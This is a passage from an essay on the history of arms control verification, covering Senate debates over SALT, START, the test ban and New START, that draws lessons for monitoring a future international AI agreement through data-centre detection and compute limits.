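The same ambiguity prevents an honest state from proving its innocence. In August 1972 Soviet officials visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Health Minister Boris Petrovsky, who led the delegation, complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the United States still had an offensive programme and that their country had to keep up. Senior intelligence officials probably knew this was false, but the scientists had no way to check.

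Daley observes that AI computing falls between these cases. A large training cluster is as easy to spot as the radar, but its chips, like a fermenter, can do both permitted and forbidden work. A rule against large undeclared clusters would be much easier to check from outside than a rule against certain kinds of research. If developers could do the forbidden work on a few hundred chips in an ordinary building, outside monitoring would probably do about as badly as it did with Biopreparat.

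### The violations nobody found

Somebody eventually discovered every case described here, which makes the monitoring record look better than it should. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* quotes Amrom Katz, an American reconnaissance expert, on this problem: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden."

A made-up example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a country commits twenty violations. Ten are conspicuous, and monitors catch nine of them. The other ten are easy to hide, and monitors catch one. To a historian who knows only of the ten that were caught, it would look as if monitors caught everything and cheats rarely tried anything subtle, though monitors missed half the violations. The average known delay before detection is misleading for the same reason, since it leaves out violations that nobody ever finds.

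*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the strongest verification system for each of three kinds of nuclear agreement has had "zero known major failures". Weaker predecessors did have known failures. International inspectors concentrated on the nuclear sites that states declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite the inspections.

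The Soviet case is easier to check than most because the state collapsed. Defectors talked, officials' papers became public and a new president admitted things that the old government had denied. These sources exposed the biological programme, but no comparably important hidden force of missile silos has come to light. This is fairly good evidence, independent of the satellites, that they counted the silos correctly. China can't be checked in this way because its archives are closed and its government is still in power. The available record would look the same whether Chinese officials had hidden nothing or had hidden something successfully.

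## The Senate and the SALT agreements, 1972 to 1980

An American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of voting senators agree, so 34 opponents in a full Senate can block one. In 1972 the Senate approved the ABM Treaty with very little argument about how the United States would verify it. When President Carter submitted SALT II in 1979, verification was one of the main subjects of the hearings. The new treaty was harder to verify because it limited the qualities of missiles as well as the number of launchers, and early in 1979 the United States lost two stations that helped it measure those qualities.

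### The argument about numbers in 1972

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved both 1972 agreements unanimously, and on 3 August the full Senate consented to the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. According to Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, the two dissenters, James Buckley of New York and James Allen of Alabama, objected because they thought it immoral to give up an available defence against nuclear attack, not because of concerns about verification.

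The Interim Agreement wasn't a treaty, and the State Department recommended that both houses of Congress approve it by joint resolution. The House did so on 18 August by 330 to 7, according to *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* (1972) in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The Senate took longer because Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state who deeply distrusted détente, wanted to add an amendment. The amendment asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". The Senate adopted it by 56 to 35 on 14 September, by Voteview's date, and only two senators opposed the agreement itself. The House accepted the amended version by 308 to 4 on 25 September, also according to Voteview.

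Jackson objected to the unequal totals, which gave the Soviet Union 1,618 land-based launchers to America's 1,054. The administration answered that the United States was ahead in multiple warheads, bombers and technology generally. According to a report reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), Jackson replied that nobody could freeze technology, and that in a permanent treaty "technology cannot substitute for numbers." Krepon's *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) quotes half a dozen of Jackson's remarks from the debate, all about equality in launchers or in throw-weight, the load a missile can carry. Krepon thinks Jackson knew he couldn't stop the 1972 agreements and was preparing a standard for judging the next one.

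William Van Cleave, who had advised the American delegation, made the same complaint at greater length to the Senate Armed Services Committee. He said the two countries had about the same number of ICBM launchers when the talks began in 1969, but the agreement accepted a large Soviet lead. Officials defended this by predicting that without a deal the Soviet Union would build 1,000 more ICBMs in five years. Van Cleave (1972) pointed out in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* that officials had previously expected Soviet construction to level off.

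Any argument that compares an agreement with an unrestrained race is weak in that it depends on a forecast of the race, which may come from the people who want the agreement. Van Cleave opposed approval but expected it, and he advised senators to vote "Yes, but", where the "but" meant more money for weapons.

Senators hardly discussed verification. In speeches on 3 August, printed in the Congressional Record, Senator Gale McGee talked about keeping a strong bargaining position and Senator Edmund Muskie complained that military spending was still rising. Neither discussed how the United States would detect cheating. This was probably partly because few American officials, according to The Space Review, doubted that the satellites could count silos. Secrecy would have made a public debate difficult anyway, since the government needed to reassure Congress about satellites whose existence it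 didn't admit.

SALT II gave Jackson the equal totals he wanted, on paper. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* describes an outline that allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads, and restricted new types of weapon. These terms were fairer than a freeze on silos but harder to monitor. Satellites could count silos, but analysts had to know a missile's dimensions and performance to tell whether it was new or a modified old one.

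### What the listening posts in Iran had supplied

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on 18 June 1979. A few months earlier, the United States had lost two listening posts near the Soviet border because of the Iranian revolution. The posts and satellites had together monitored most Soviet missile tests. Analysts could work out a missile's length, diameter and launch weight from the results, according to Time's *Spies in the Sky*.

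These measurements mattered because the treaty allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, and an existing missile counted as new if a key characteristic changed by more than 5 percent. Making a missile 8 percent heavier, for example, could violate the treaty.

In April the CIA director, Stansfield Turner, briefed senators on the loss. Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, concluded that nothing could make up for it and that verifying the treaty would be impossible. Defense Secretary Harold Brown replied in a statement, printed in full in The New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979). He accepted that recovering everything the posts had provided would take until 1983 or 1984, but estimated that recovering enough to verify the treaty adequately would take about a year.

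The gap of a year didn't worry Brown much, because a new Soviet ICBM needed about 20 flight tests spread over several years. The remaining sensors might miss some flights and some of the data from others, but analysts would judge the missile on the whole series. A simple calculation supports his view. If the sensors had only a 50 percent chance of getting good data from each flight, they would get about ten good recordings on average over 20 flights, and the chance of getting fewer than five would be about 0.6 percent.

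But this assumes that the failures are independent of each other. If the Soviet Union found a way to deny the United States the same measurement on every flight, analysts would learn no more about it from 20 tests than from one.

### The quarrel over encryption

The Soviet Union encrypted telemetry from its missile tests. American negotiators wanted to ban the practice, but the two sides compromised by allowing encryption except where it impeded verification of the treaty.

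The compromise was awkward to enforce. The United States couldn't easily prove that a signal it couldn't read contained information it needed. To make a convincing complaint, it might also have had to reveal what its stations could pick up. An outright ban on encryption would have avoided both problems, because any encrypted signal would have been a violation.

Robert Byrd, the Senate's Democratic leader, visited Brezhnev in July 1979 to explain how the Senate would handle the SALT II treaty. Their conversation was tense at times, especially when they discussed verification, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*.

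Even without encryption, the 5 percent rule required precise measurements. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one test could give an estimate of a missile's weight that was off by 10 percent. A missile that had grown by 8 percent might then appear not to have grown. If the errors were random, averaging ten good recordings would reduce a 10 percent error to about 3 percent (10/√10 ≈ 3.2). Averaging wouldn't help if analysts had made the same wrong assumption about every flight, for example about the density of the fuel.

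The paper in the CIA's declassified files that alleges massive Soviet camouflage also criticizes the treaty's preamble for not mentioning trust. The objection is weak because the administration's whole case was that the United States could check the limits that mattered without relying on trust.

### Senator Glenn

In the spring of 1979 Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, counted 40 senators strongly for the SALT II treaty, ten leaning towards it, 20 undecided, ten probably against and 20 firmly against, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. Carter needed 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, so even if he kept everyone who was leaning his way, he had to win 17 of the 20 undecided.

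John Glenn of Ohio, the former astronaut, was the most important senator among those with doubts about verification. He was a Democrat who generally favoured arms control, but he told Carter that the loss of the Iranian posts worried him and that he would oppose the treaty unless he was convinced the United States could verify compliance with it. He sat on the Foreign Relations Committee and had read the secret intelligence study, so colleagues had reason to take his opinion seriously.

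By July he was considering three conditions, which Marsh (1979), in *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, listed:

- Both countries would announce every missile test in advance, including tests that stayed inside their own territory.
- They would agree voluntarily not to encrypt telemetry. If the Soviet Union refused, the United States might encrypt whatever the Soviet Union did.
- The administration would tell the relevant Senate committees whenever either side took a complaint to the Standing Consultative Commission.

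Advance notice would have let the United States position ships and aircraft. The threat to encrypt in return seems less useful, because American encryption would have denied information to Soviet analysts without giving American analysts any.

Glenn's main disagreement with Brown was about timing. In October he said he was "at odds" with the administration because good enough monitoring depended too much on systems that were still under development. Brown's estimate of a year assumed that those programmes stayed on schedule. A senator who voted for the treaty before they were ready would be accepting weaker monitoring for a time, with only a promise that it would improve. Brown could answer that a missile programme takes longer than a year to become dangerous, and that the posts were gone with or without a treaty.

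On 25 October the Foreign Relations Committee met in secret and rejected two of Glenn's proposals. One would have barred the Soviet Union from impeding American monitoring of telemetry. The other, on notice of tests, lost by 10 to 5, according to *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979). The administration regarded such changes as "killer amendments" that would force a renegotiation that might fail. Glenn said he was disappointed but still hoped to vote for the treaty that year if the lost capability could be rebuilt in time.

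### What the committees found

The Senate had set up an intelligence committee since the first SALT votes, and it produced the most detailed assessment. The public version is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States to Monitor the* SALT II Treaty (1979). The committee separated the treaty's provisions by how well American agencies could monitor them under current Soviet practices:

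| Type of provision | Confidence in monitoring |
|---|---|
| Most limits on numbers | High or high-moderate |
| Most limits on the qualities of weapons | High to moderate |
| Some provisions, which the committee did not name | Low |

A footnote explained that these grades described the uncertainty of the monitoring and did "not suggest the military significance" of that uncertainty. In the notation used earlier, the committee was estimating *d*, the smallest violation that monitors would reliably detect in time, and left senators to judge *s*, the smallest violation that would change the balance. A grade that was acceptable for a minor limit might therefore be too low for a crucial one.

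The committee concluded that the treaty improved American monitoring overall, since without it the Soviet Union would be free to conceal whatever it liked. This goes further than the claim that a deal involves no loss of information. But the committee warned that the Soviet Union could legally change some practices in ways that made monitoring harder, and that the treaty didn't specify which collection systems counted as national technical means.

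The committee openly acknowledged earlier surprises. In 1972 the United States had let the Soviet Union have more missile submarines, partly because Soviet submarines had to travel further to reach their targets. A new Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-8, then turned out to have a longer range than expected, which reduced that disadvantage. American intelligence could count the submarines well but had failed to predict what they would carry. The committee recommended asking outside experts to invent ways of cheating, so that analysts would know which warning signs to look for.

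It also found that officials had temporarily withheld intelligence about possible SALT I violations from colleagues who needed it. Congress, which then had no committee overseeing intelligence, didn't get the information either. So the calm of the early 1970s is weak evidence that senators had examined the monitoring and found it satisfactory.

On the day the committee's findings came out, the White House said they confirmed its view that the treaty was adequately verifiable (*Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, 1979). The committee hadn't said that. Its unanimous report left each senator to decide whether verification was adequate. *Panel in Senate Said to Question Verifying of Pact* (Mohr, 1979) reported that members had softened the text to satisfy opponents of the treaty, some of whom had considered writing a minority report.

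In the Armed Services Committee's hearings, critics concentrated on what the treaty allowed. *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel* (Kaiser, 1979) describes how they pressed Brown about imbalances and omissions that they thought unfair to the United States. One complaint was that the treaty didn't count the Backfire, a Soviet bomber. In December the committee voted 10 to 0, with seven abstentions, to adopt a report opposing the treaty as it stood. The Foreign Relations Committee had already voted 9 to 6 in favour of the treaty, and its report, *Salt II Treaty* (1979), appeared in November with minority views attached.

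The distinction between counting and measuring still matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* cites SALT II as a precedent for a new nuclear agreement that satellites could check, and most of the tasks it assigns to satellites involve counting. A limit on the number of large AI data centres would also be a counting rule. A limit on the efficiency of training methods would be more like the 5 percent rule, except that AI developers, unlike missile designers, don't have to run their tests where other countries can observe them.

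### What stopped SALT II

By late July, some doubts about verification were fading. Senators Joseph Biden and James Exon said they found the treaty verifiable. So did Barry Goldwater, the senior Republican on the Intelligence Committee, who had previously doubted it. But Goldwater still intended to vote against the treaty, so his opposition, at least, did not depend on verification.

Other senators wanted more money for defence. Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, asked for the military budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation in return for his support. Henry Kissinger also called for a build-up when he testified that summer. Time's *Kissinger's testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* judged that the main question was now which measures would accompany the treaty. In October Byrd refused to schedule a vote until Carter had shown the Senate his military spending plans.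 These demands resembled Van Cleave's "Yes, but" of 1972, and better sensors would not have satisfied them.

Several senators then said they wouldn't vote for SALT II unless the Soviet Union withdrew a brigade stationed in Cuba. The brigade had nothing to do with missile limits, but the dispute used up time and goodwill. Byrd endorsed the treaty later in October, when one Senate source told Guidry that the outcome was "too close to call".

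In late December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the floor debate, and the Senate never voted. The Senate therefore did not reject SALT II as unverifiable, though nobody can show that the treaty would have passed. Verification could have decided a close vote, since Glenn was still waiting for the lost capability to be restored.

### Keeping to a treaty that was never ratified

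Carter said that the United States would observe the treaty's limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Ronald Reagan had called it "fatally flawed", but he kept to it until 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). That November the United States went over one of the ceilings by fitting cruise missiles to another bomber.

Reagan accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty first. A December 1985 report, which he quoted in *National Security Decision Directive 260*, listed SALT II among the legal obligations or political commitments it said Moscow had violated. His administration mainly charged that the Soviet Union had encrypted telemetry in ways that impeded verification and had tested a second new ICBM, the SS-25. Soviet officials said the SS-25 was a permitted modification of an older missile, the SS-13. The Americans thought it differed from the SS-13 by more than the 5 percent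 allowed.

These two subjects had worried the treaty's critics in 1979. American intelligence detected both the encryption and the missile, but it could not secure agreement about what they meant. Although they had not ratified the treaty, the two sides stayed fairly close to its numerical limits for several years, probably because each expected the other to build more if it exceeded them.

By October 1987 the House had voted repeatedly to make the launcher limits binding on the president. The Senate had previously backed only a nonbinding resolution, but a vote it held that month made it more likely that Congress would send Reagan a defence bill requiring him to obey the limits.

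## The Senate from the INF Treaty to New START

In 1987 the Soviet Union agreed to allow American inspectors at its missile bases, which it had refused to do for forty years. Between 1988 and 2010 the Senate voted on several agreements that provided for inspections, including the five in the table. The first two passed with little trouble, but the other three met much more opposition, which suggests that senators had not only been waiting for better monitoring.

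| Agreement and year of vote | President | Main checks besides satellites | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Reagan | Inspections of bases and missile destruction; permanent watch at one factory on each side | 93–5 |
| START I, 1992 | G. H. W. Bush | Similar inspections, plus warhead checks and unencrypted missile-test data | 93–6 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Clinton | Declarations, routine inspections, challenge inspections | 74–26 |
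| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1999 | Clinton | Worldwide sensor network; inspections of suspicious events | 48–51 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | Up to 18 inspections a year; serial numbers for missiles | 71–26 |

### Missiles and chemicals

The INF Treaty required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited the missile bases that each side had listed and the sites where it destroyed the missiles (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026). Inspectors were also stationed permanently at the gates of factories in Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah. According to Smith's *Verification After the New START Treaty* (2020), the inspectors at the gate counted missiles leaving a declared factory, while each country used national technical means to look for undeclared ones. Bryan Smith had worked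 for President Reagan's chief verification expert and later joined the staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee.

The main objection to the treaty's verification was that the Soviet Union could hide missiles from inspectors. American agencies disagreed about how many SS-20s, the most important of the banned missiles, the Soviet Union had built. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate was well above the number Moscow declared, and opponents such as Senator Jesse Helms warned of a secret reserve. Inspectors had no right to search undeclared sites, so they couldn't determine whether one existed. But the complete ban made satellite monitoring easier, because even one SS-20 in the open would be a violation. The Soviet army also couldn't test hidden missiles or train with them without risking discovery.

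START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile, so negotiators used a counting rule that assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, based mainly on its flight tests. If a type counted as ten warheads and satellites found 50 missiles of that type, the total was 500, whatever was actually inside. The treaty also banned the encryption of test data, which had caused so much trouble under SALT II.

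Mobile missiles remained the weak point. According to Smith, satellites could provide a confident count of the other deployed missiles but not of these. The treaty therefore limited spare mobile missiles and kept inspectors at the gates of the factories that assembled them. Only six senators voted against it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was harder to verify than either missile treaty, since ordinary chemical plants can make many of the ingredients of chemical weapons. In 1984, Vice President George Bush presented negotiators with the Reagan administration's demand for inspections anywhere, with no right of refusal. Krepon, writing for the Stimson Center before negotiators had finished the text, expected the final arrangements to fall well short of this demand, and they did. In challenge inspections, for example, the inspected state can limit what the inspectors see.

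CIA director James Woolsey told senators in 1994 that he could not claim high confidence in detecting violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention, especially small ones. Opponents emphasized this and the countries that would refuse to join. Supporters answered that the United States was destroying its own chemical weapons anyway. The Senate approved the convention with 29 Republican votes, despite the discouraging intelligence judgment.

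### The test ban and the muffled explosion

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Clinton signed in 1996, forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. Sensors cannot verify a limit of zero, so senators had to decide how large a test would have to be to matter.

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world. More than half record seismic waves, and the rest detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere or sample the air for radioactive material. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves, which analysts can usually tell apart if the signal is strong. A weak signal may reach only a few stations, and analysts have to distinguish it from thousands of small earthquakes and mine blasts. The negotiators designed the network to detect an unconcealed explosion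 of about one kiloton (1,000 tonnes of TNT), roughly one-fifteenth the power of the Hiroshima bomb.

A country could try to hide a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. The hot gas expands before it reaches the walls, so less of its energy turns into seismic waves. Seismologists call this decoupling. In the late 1950s the physicist Albert Latter calculated, at Edward Teller's request, that it would make a bomb much harder to detect. In 1966 American scientists tried it with an explosion equivalent to 380 tonnes of TNT, in a cavity that an earlier nuclear test had left in a Mississippi salt dome. The signal was about 70 times weaker than it would have been in solid salt, so the explosion looked like one of about five tonnes.

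Doing the same in secret would be much harder. To muffle one kiloton fully in deep salt, a country would need a cavity roughly 50 metres across, and the volume needed rises in proportion to the yield. The country would have to remove the salt without satellites detecting it, stop radioactive gas from escaping, and predict the yield of an untried device, because an explosion larger than planned would be less muffled. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that no country could be confident of hiding a test larger than one or two kilotons.

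The panel put *d*, the smallest violation that monitors would reliably detect, at one or two kilotons, even against a determined cheat. It was harder to determine *s*, the smallest violation that would change the balance. Supporters thought a nuclear power would learn little of importance from tests below *d*, while opponents thought Russia could use them to develop new low-yield weapons. Daley observes that each camp chose assumptions about cavities that suited its case. Opponents stressed how easy evasion might be, and supporters stressed how difficult. Both camps made real technical claims, but neither camp's standard followed from the science alone.

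Shortly before the vote in October 1999, The Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded it couldn't monitor small Russian tests precisely enough to be sure of compliance. Most of the monitoring network also hadn't been built yet. But senators had other worries that better seismometers would not have resolved. The Arms Control Association lists doubts about whether the treaty would help stop the spread of nuclear weapons, whether the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing, and whether a ban should be permanent.

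The test ban treaty fell 19 votes short, as Inside Defense noted, and only four Republicans supported it. Clinton then asked John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to consult senators of both parties. In *Findings and Recommendations Concerning the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Shalikashvili, 2001), he supported ratification and proposed ways to win over doubters. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

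The argument about muffling revived in 2026. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, quotes an American official who said that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide its testing. The official also said that China had prepared for tests of hundreds of tonnes, which is below the size the network was designed to detect. The organisation that runs the network disputes the claim. If the claim is true, the treaty's critics were right that a state might try to hide a test, but that wouldn't show that China gained much from the test or that American intelligence had missed it.

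### Senator Bond's case against New START

START I expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it 14 to 4 in September 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2010).

Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican, was vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee. In a Senate speech that November, *New START Treaty* (Bond, 2010), he said he had been inclined to support the treaty until classified intelligence changed his mind. Smith had drafted the secret critique of the treaty's verification for the committee's Republicans, and he later explained four of its objections in public.

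One argument was that Russia had broken most of its earlier arms agreements and so needed stricter checks. The others were more technical. New START dropped the counting rules and instead counted the warheads actually loaded on each missile toward a total limit of 1,550. American inspectors could examine warheads on only ten visits a year, which Smith says covered 2 to 3 percent of the force. If they found a missile with more warheads than declared, they couldn't conclude that Russia had exceeded the total limit, and even if every missile they saw matched its declaration, they wouldn't know whether the others did.

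Smith considered breakout even more serious. Russia could legally test a missile with many warheads, deploy it with one and keep the rest in storage. In a crisis it could load the spares quickly, and so could the United States. The treaty also dropped the limits on spare mobile missiles and ended the monitoring at Votkinsk. According to Pentagon testimony from 1991, monitoring there and at its counterpart in Utah had cost the United States $12.4 million a year. Smith thought this was a very small saving for the monitoring lost.

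The State Department published a reply on 24 November. Smith says it barely engaged with Bond's reasoning and amounted to a list of the treaty's many checks and the important people who preferred it to no treaty. The administration had made a better argument in July, when James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, testified that Russian cheating or breakout would have little effect because American forces could still retaliate, as Senator James Inhofe recalled in the Congressional Record (2010). This was the same standard Brown had used in 1979. Bond was mainly worried about *d*, while Miller's argument was that *s* was very large.

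Supporters also disputed the unfavourable comparison with START I. One opponent complained in the Congressional Record that START I had involved 600 inspections, while New START would allow only 180 in ten years. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation answered that New START's 18 annual inspections were equivalent to 28 under START I, and that they had to cover 35 sites in Russia instead of 70 in four countries. START I's 600 inspections over 15 years averaged about 0.57 per site each year. New START's rate was 0.51, or 0.8 if inspections that combined two of the old ones count twice. So the new treaty wasn't much weaker on this measure, and may have been stronger.

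Bond's point about sampling is also weaker than it looks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Responding to Senator Bond on New START* says he made a statistical error, and an example shows how a small sample can be informative. Suppose Russia had 400 deployed missiles and secretly added one warhead to each of 155 of them, putting it 10 percent over the limit. If inspectors chose ten missiles at random in a year, they would have about a 0.7 percent chance (0.6125¹⁰) of missing every overloaded one. If Russia instead put three extra warheads on each of 52 missiles, that chance would be about 25 percent after one year and 6 percent after two. A mismatch with the declared count would prove that the declaration was false, but not that the total was over the limit. The example assumes that Russia couldn't remove warheads after learning which missile the inspectors had picked.

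The breakout objection is harder to answer, because Russia could prepare for breakout without violating the treaty. Smith says that intelligence agencies probably worried about breakout more than about any other monitoring problem, and that they discounted cheating on the warhead limit because legal preparation would suit Russia better. The Senate responded by requiring the president to certify every year that national technical means could give timely warning of a Russian breakout. Presidents Obama and Trump both did so. Smith concedes that Russia appeared to comply but adds that nobody could really know.

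An AI agreement would face the same choice between limiting capability and limiting use. A cap on chips resembles START I's counting rules because it limits what a country could do without requiring inspectors to find out what it is doing. A cap on training runs is more like New START, because it leaves a country with the chips it would need for breakout.

### Adequacy as a political settlement

Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, has studied these arguments since the 1980s. In her doctoral thesis, *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (Gallagher, 1990), she argued that governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want a deal and believe that workable checks won't be too burdensome. Opponents of a deal exploit the real difficulties of verification to block it. So even when evidence shows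 what sensors will probably miss, politicians still have to decide how much of that risk to accept.

*Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (Gallagher 2019) describes three groups in the debate over verification. The officials who called verification "adequate" thought the main danger was an accidental or panicked nuclear war, so small violations didn't worry them. Reagan's officials thought the danger was an aggressive Soviet Union that could profit from even a slight advantage, so they demanded much stricter verification. Others opposed any legal limit on American weapons and supported strict verification because they expected Moscow to refuse it. Better sensors can't settle a dispute among these groups, because the groups disagree about what a violation would do.

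Gallagher's account has some independent support. Gleason describes how the Reagan administration rejected limits on anti-satellite weapons because they might have restricted missile defences in space, but publicly blamed verification. Krass wrote in the SIPRI book that political shifts elsewhere were far more likely to change attitudes to verification than to result from them. But Gallagher has a stake in the test ban, since she directed Shalikashvili's task force and was the main author of its report, according to her CV (Gallagher 2026).

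Senate support for arms control treaties did not consistently depend on how easy they were to monitor. The missile treaties of 1988 and 1992 fit that pattern, but the Chemical Weapons Convention passed despite Woolsey's doubts, and 26 senators voted against New START even though it provided for inspectors. The clearest counterexample is the Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin promised to cut their deployed warheads. The Senate approved it 95 to 0 although, as Krepon points out, it had no verification provisions of its own. Some critics of New START regarded it as a model.

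The president's party fits the votes better. Among the five agreements in the table and the Moscow Treaty, the three voted on under Republican presidents each drew at most six votes against, while the three voted on under Democrats drew 26, 51 and 26. START II, another missile treaty with inspections, is an exception. The Senate approved it by 87 votes to 4 in 1996, when Clinton was president, though George H. W. Bush had signed it. Gallagher says that some Republicans opposed the test ban for partisan reasons and would have voted for it if a Republican administration had negotiated it. On New START, every Democrat and independent who voted was in favour, while Republicans voted two to one against.

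But party can't explain everything. Clinton was president for both the chemical convention and the test ban, yet Republican support fell from 29 votes for the first to four for the second. Richard Lugar, a Republican senator with a long record of supporting arms control, voted against the test ban and for New START. James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, also opposed the test ban, but the American Security Project (2010) lists him among New START's supporters. People like them cared about what the United States was giving up. The chemical convention banned weapons the country was already destroying, and New START allowed it to keep a large arsenal. The test ban would have permanently ended nuclear testing, which some of them thought the country might need.

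Bond and Smith are the best evidence against Gallagher. Both say they wanted to support New START until they studied its verification. If so, they applied a technical standard and reached a conclusion they hadn't wanted. But Bond also objected that Moscow was using the treaty to restrict American missile defences (The Washington Times, 2010), and better inspections wouldn't have resolved that objection. Still, treating every technical objection as politically motivated would make Gallagher's theory impossible to refute. A fair test would be whether senators change their votes when monitoring improves. John Glenn might have provided one over SALT II, but the Senate never voted on the treaty.

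These votes are too few to separate the influences reliably, but they suggest that monitoring capability affects which objections are plausible, while party and strategic preference determine how many senators find them sufficient. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, about what size of undeclared training run monitors must be able to detect and how quickly. He writes that some objections will expose real defects and others will be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements."

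### How New START ended

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia formally refused them in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in violation of the treaty, and the next month Putin suspended Russian participation. According to Gleason, the United States still judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American security.

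New START expired on 5 February 2026 and had no successor by April, Mayhew and colleagues report. Krepon had warned in 2010 that rejecting the treaty would leave the United States with no inspections and weaker legal protection for its monitoring satellites. Its expiry had the same effect. American satellites still photograph Russian missile fields, but there is no agreed limit to check the images against, and the treaty no longer forbids Russia from interfering with the satellites. Proposals for a remotely verified successor aim to do without inspectors, whose access depended on Russian consent.

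### The legal routes for an AI agreement

A president could submit an AI agreement with China to the Senate as a treaty, which would need the same two-thirds majority as the arms treaties. Of the five agreements in the table, only those of 1988 and 1992 had more than seven votes to spare.

The president could instead ask both houses of Congress to approve the agreement by ordinary legislation, as Nixon did with the Interim Agreement of 1972. That takes a simple majority in each house, although Senate opponents can usually force supporters to find 60 votes to end debate. A 1961 law allows the president to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way only by treaty or with the approval of Congress. Whether it would apply to commercial chips or a private company's training runs is unclear, since Congress did not have them in mind when it passed the law.

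The third possibility is a political commitment, which isn't legally binding and needs no vote. Examples include the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which President Trump abandoned in 2018 without asking Congress. This route is quick, but the other side has to consider that the next president might not keep the promise.

Gallagher describes a double bind in which any agreement acceptable to the Senate is likely to be unacceptable to the other country, and vice versa. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists a similar political obstacle, the question of whether most elected officials in the United States would support anything that Russian or Chinese leaders would sign. Both observations favour a political commitment over a treaty, but the choice also affects verification. The president can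 point satellites at Chinese data centres without new legislation, but letting Chinese inspectors into American AI companies would probably require a law, as foreign inspections of chemical plants did. Congress passed the chemical inspection law in 1998, and it allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

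## What frontier AI development shows to outside observers

The best public evidence of what an analyst could learn from satellite pictures of data centres comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that published a map of large AI data centres in November 2025 and has kept adding to it. Epoch works from commercial satellite images, building permits and company statements. Its results could understate what a government would see in China, because an intelligence agency has better sensors, or overstate it, because Epoch mostly studies American companies that aren't trying to hide.

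### Buildings

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation connecting the site to the grid. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) adds that a building of similar size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

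Anyone can watch for the first signs of construction using free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, whose ten-metre pixels are sharp enough to show land clearing and large buildings. Clearing for Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia began in October 2023, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the first building in operation by June 2025. Spotting the clearing would have given an observer about 20 months' notice, though cleared land looks much the same whether the owner plans a data centre or a factory.

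The Federation of American Scientists tracked a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where two fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024. Five months later, the company Khazna announced that it was building a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre there. In April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the visible metal framework was only nearing completion in August. Satellite images are good for checking public claims of this kind.

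Finding an unknown site is harder. The Federation doubts that analysts could reliably identify even very large data centres from scratch, because many of the buildings look generic. Epoch usually starts with a lead. For example, its researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched the county and recognised buildings like ones they had seen in Indiana. A secret project would try to avoid such news coverage. The Krasnoyarsk radar may have gone unnoticed for years for a similar reason, since nobody expected a radar there.

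### Power supply and cooling

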